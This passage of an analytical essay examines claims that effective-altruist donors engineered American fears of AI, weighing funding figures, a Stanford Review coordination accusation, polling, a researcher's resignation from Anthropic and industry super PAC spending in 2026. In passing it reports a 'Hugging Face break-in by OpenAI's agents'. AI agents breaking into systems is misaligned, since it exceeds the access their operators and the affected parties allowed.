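Counting pledges inflates the figures further. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, put the network's spending at $5.9 billion and its public pledges at another $37.8 billion. The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes the *New York Post*'s coverage of these numbers and calls that coverage deceptive. Even by the Bull Moose Project's own count, only $611 million, about a tenth of the $5.9 billion, went to candidates, political groups that hide their donors and AI safety organizations. Pledges of future spending can't explain what Americans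 already believe.

Most of the AI safety money donors spent went to research. Weiss-Blatt's billion-dollar figure, as Roytburg describes it, covers efforts to both study and reduce AI risk. Spending on restraint advocacy was far smaller. Based on known and estimated figures, the two PauseAI groups, ControlAI, MIRI and FLI's media department spent roughly $28 million to $34 million between 2023 and 2025, about 3 percent of Sacks's billion-dollar figure. That range assumes ControlAI spent its estimated budget in both 2024 and 2025, and it counts all of MIRI's research and all of FLI's media work as restraint advocacy. It excludes Stop AI and any campaign work by FLI's contractors.

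His charge would be fairer if it targeted efforts to raise awareness rather than calls for a pause. Donors paid for animated videos, newsroom salaries and online creators, usually without asking for any policy. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 safety groups were recruiting more creators to warn about AI. It added that most experts saw no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity. Viewers often can't tell who paid, so complaints about hidden influence have some basis.

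Open Philanthropy's spokesperson told Roytburg that the organization supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage AI's risks and gain its benefits. That fairly describes most of its known grants, but it doesn't show how much those grants changed public opinion.

### The Stanford Review's account

In October 2026, the *Stanford Review*, a student newspaper, published a more specific accusation. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) argues that effective altruists had prepared a campaign for a government slowdown and used three events that year to launch it: the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, an open letter from 1,300 employees of AI companies, and a resignation from Anthropic.

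The account consists mostly of connections between people and organizations. Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, a nonprofit, helped organize the employees' letter, which asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. SFF funds Encode. Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's two leaders, had worked at Longview Philanthropy, which once received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund. Steven Adler, the other leader, had donated to a political committee that gets most of its money from Public First. Two congressmen who introduced AI bills two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in had accepted donations from Anthropic.

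These connections show that the people involved share funders and acquaintances, but not that any of them planned the campaign together. Some of the connections are very weak, such as an account on the Effective Altruism Forum or a talk at a conference ten years earlier. OpenAI's own disclosure started the sequence of events, and one foundation would have difficulty recruiting 1,300 employees at rival companies.

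Still, some preparation is plausible. CAIP's strategy had been to have a bill and trusted advisers ready for the next AI disaster, and introducing a bill within two days suggests that someone had done some of the work in advance. Advocates would call that competence, and the gun lobby and the insurance industry also prepare in advance.

Wang's account also seems to conflict with Holly Elmore's. Elmore thinks effective altruist money protected Anthropic from calls for a pause, while Wang presents Anthropic's donations as part of a push to slow AI down. Both could be partly right if Anthropic's backers prefer rules that the company can accept. That explanation would fit the grants better than a plot to stop or shield AI.

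### What moved public opinion

Sacks's main evidence that the money had worked was a poll in which 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent of Americans. But the gap is older than the campaigns. Ipsos found 78 percent and 35 percent when it asked a similar question at the end of 2021, before PauseAI or ControlAI existed and before OpenAI released ChatGPT. American optimism was slightly higher in the poll Sacks cited. Open Philanthropy had already been making AI safety grants since 2015, but most of that early money paid for research that the public never saw.

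Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, replied to Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and lost jobs, which are not the dangers the wealthy donors talk about. If donors had planted the public's fears, people should have been afraid of extinction instead.

By September 2026 that reply was somewhat less convincing, because many people now shared the donors' main fear, whatever else worried them. *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a *Politico* poll in which 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Among Trump's voters, 17 percent thought this almost certain, as did the same share of Harris's voters.

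The timing points to a cause other than grants. On September 8, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic as people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. Coxon's posts had drawn 173 million views by late September, close to what ControlAI's videos and advertisements reached in all of 2025. Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that AI's importance to the public had risen more in a week than in the whole year before.

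An insider's resignation cost donors nothing, but they had helped lay the groundwork by spending years funding the research, forums and organizations in which people estimated the probability of human extinction, as well as some of the journalists who could explain the risk. Polls can't separate the gradual effect of this funding on public opinion from the effect of one dramatic week or of people's own experience with AI.

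Trump called the warnings a conspiracy, and members of his administration blamed effective altruism by name. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) observes that anti-AI feeling seemed to grow after these attacks began. The attacks may have drawn more attention to the subject, or they may have had no effect on a trend that was already under way.

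### Who backs the critics

The critics also have rich backers. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on Twitter from dozens of accounts and sorted them into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a doomer cult. Posts using each line of attack increased sharply just after Coxon's resignation. Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the White House, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz or Leading the Future, the industry's super PAC.

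He used keyword searches to find accounts that were already promoting this criticism, so his data can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. He conceded that safety groups were also well funded and deserved skepticism. Some of the loudest critics had no known industry ties, and a few on the left dismissed fears about AI as industry hype.

Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, found that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterms as of November 6. Supporters of the industry spent $27.9 million, and safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had each given $25 million to Leading the Future's network, and Greg Brockman and his wife Anna another $25 million.

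By late 2026, the people warning about AI were no longer the poorer side, at least in this kind of spending. The older description of a few underfunded activists facing an industry now fits the pause groups much better than it fits AI safety as a whole.

Money doesn't explain all the election results either. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centers, across ten states. None of the main grants to pause and ban groups was for fighting local data centers.
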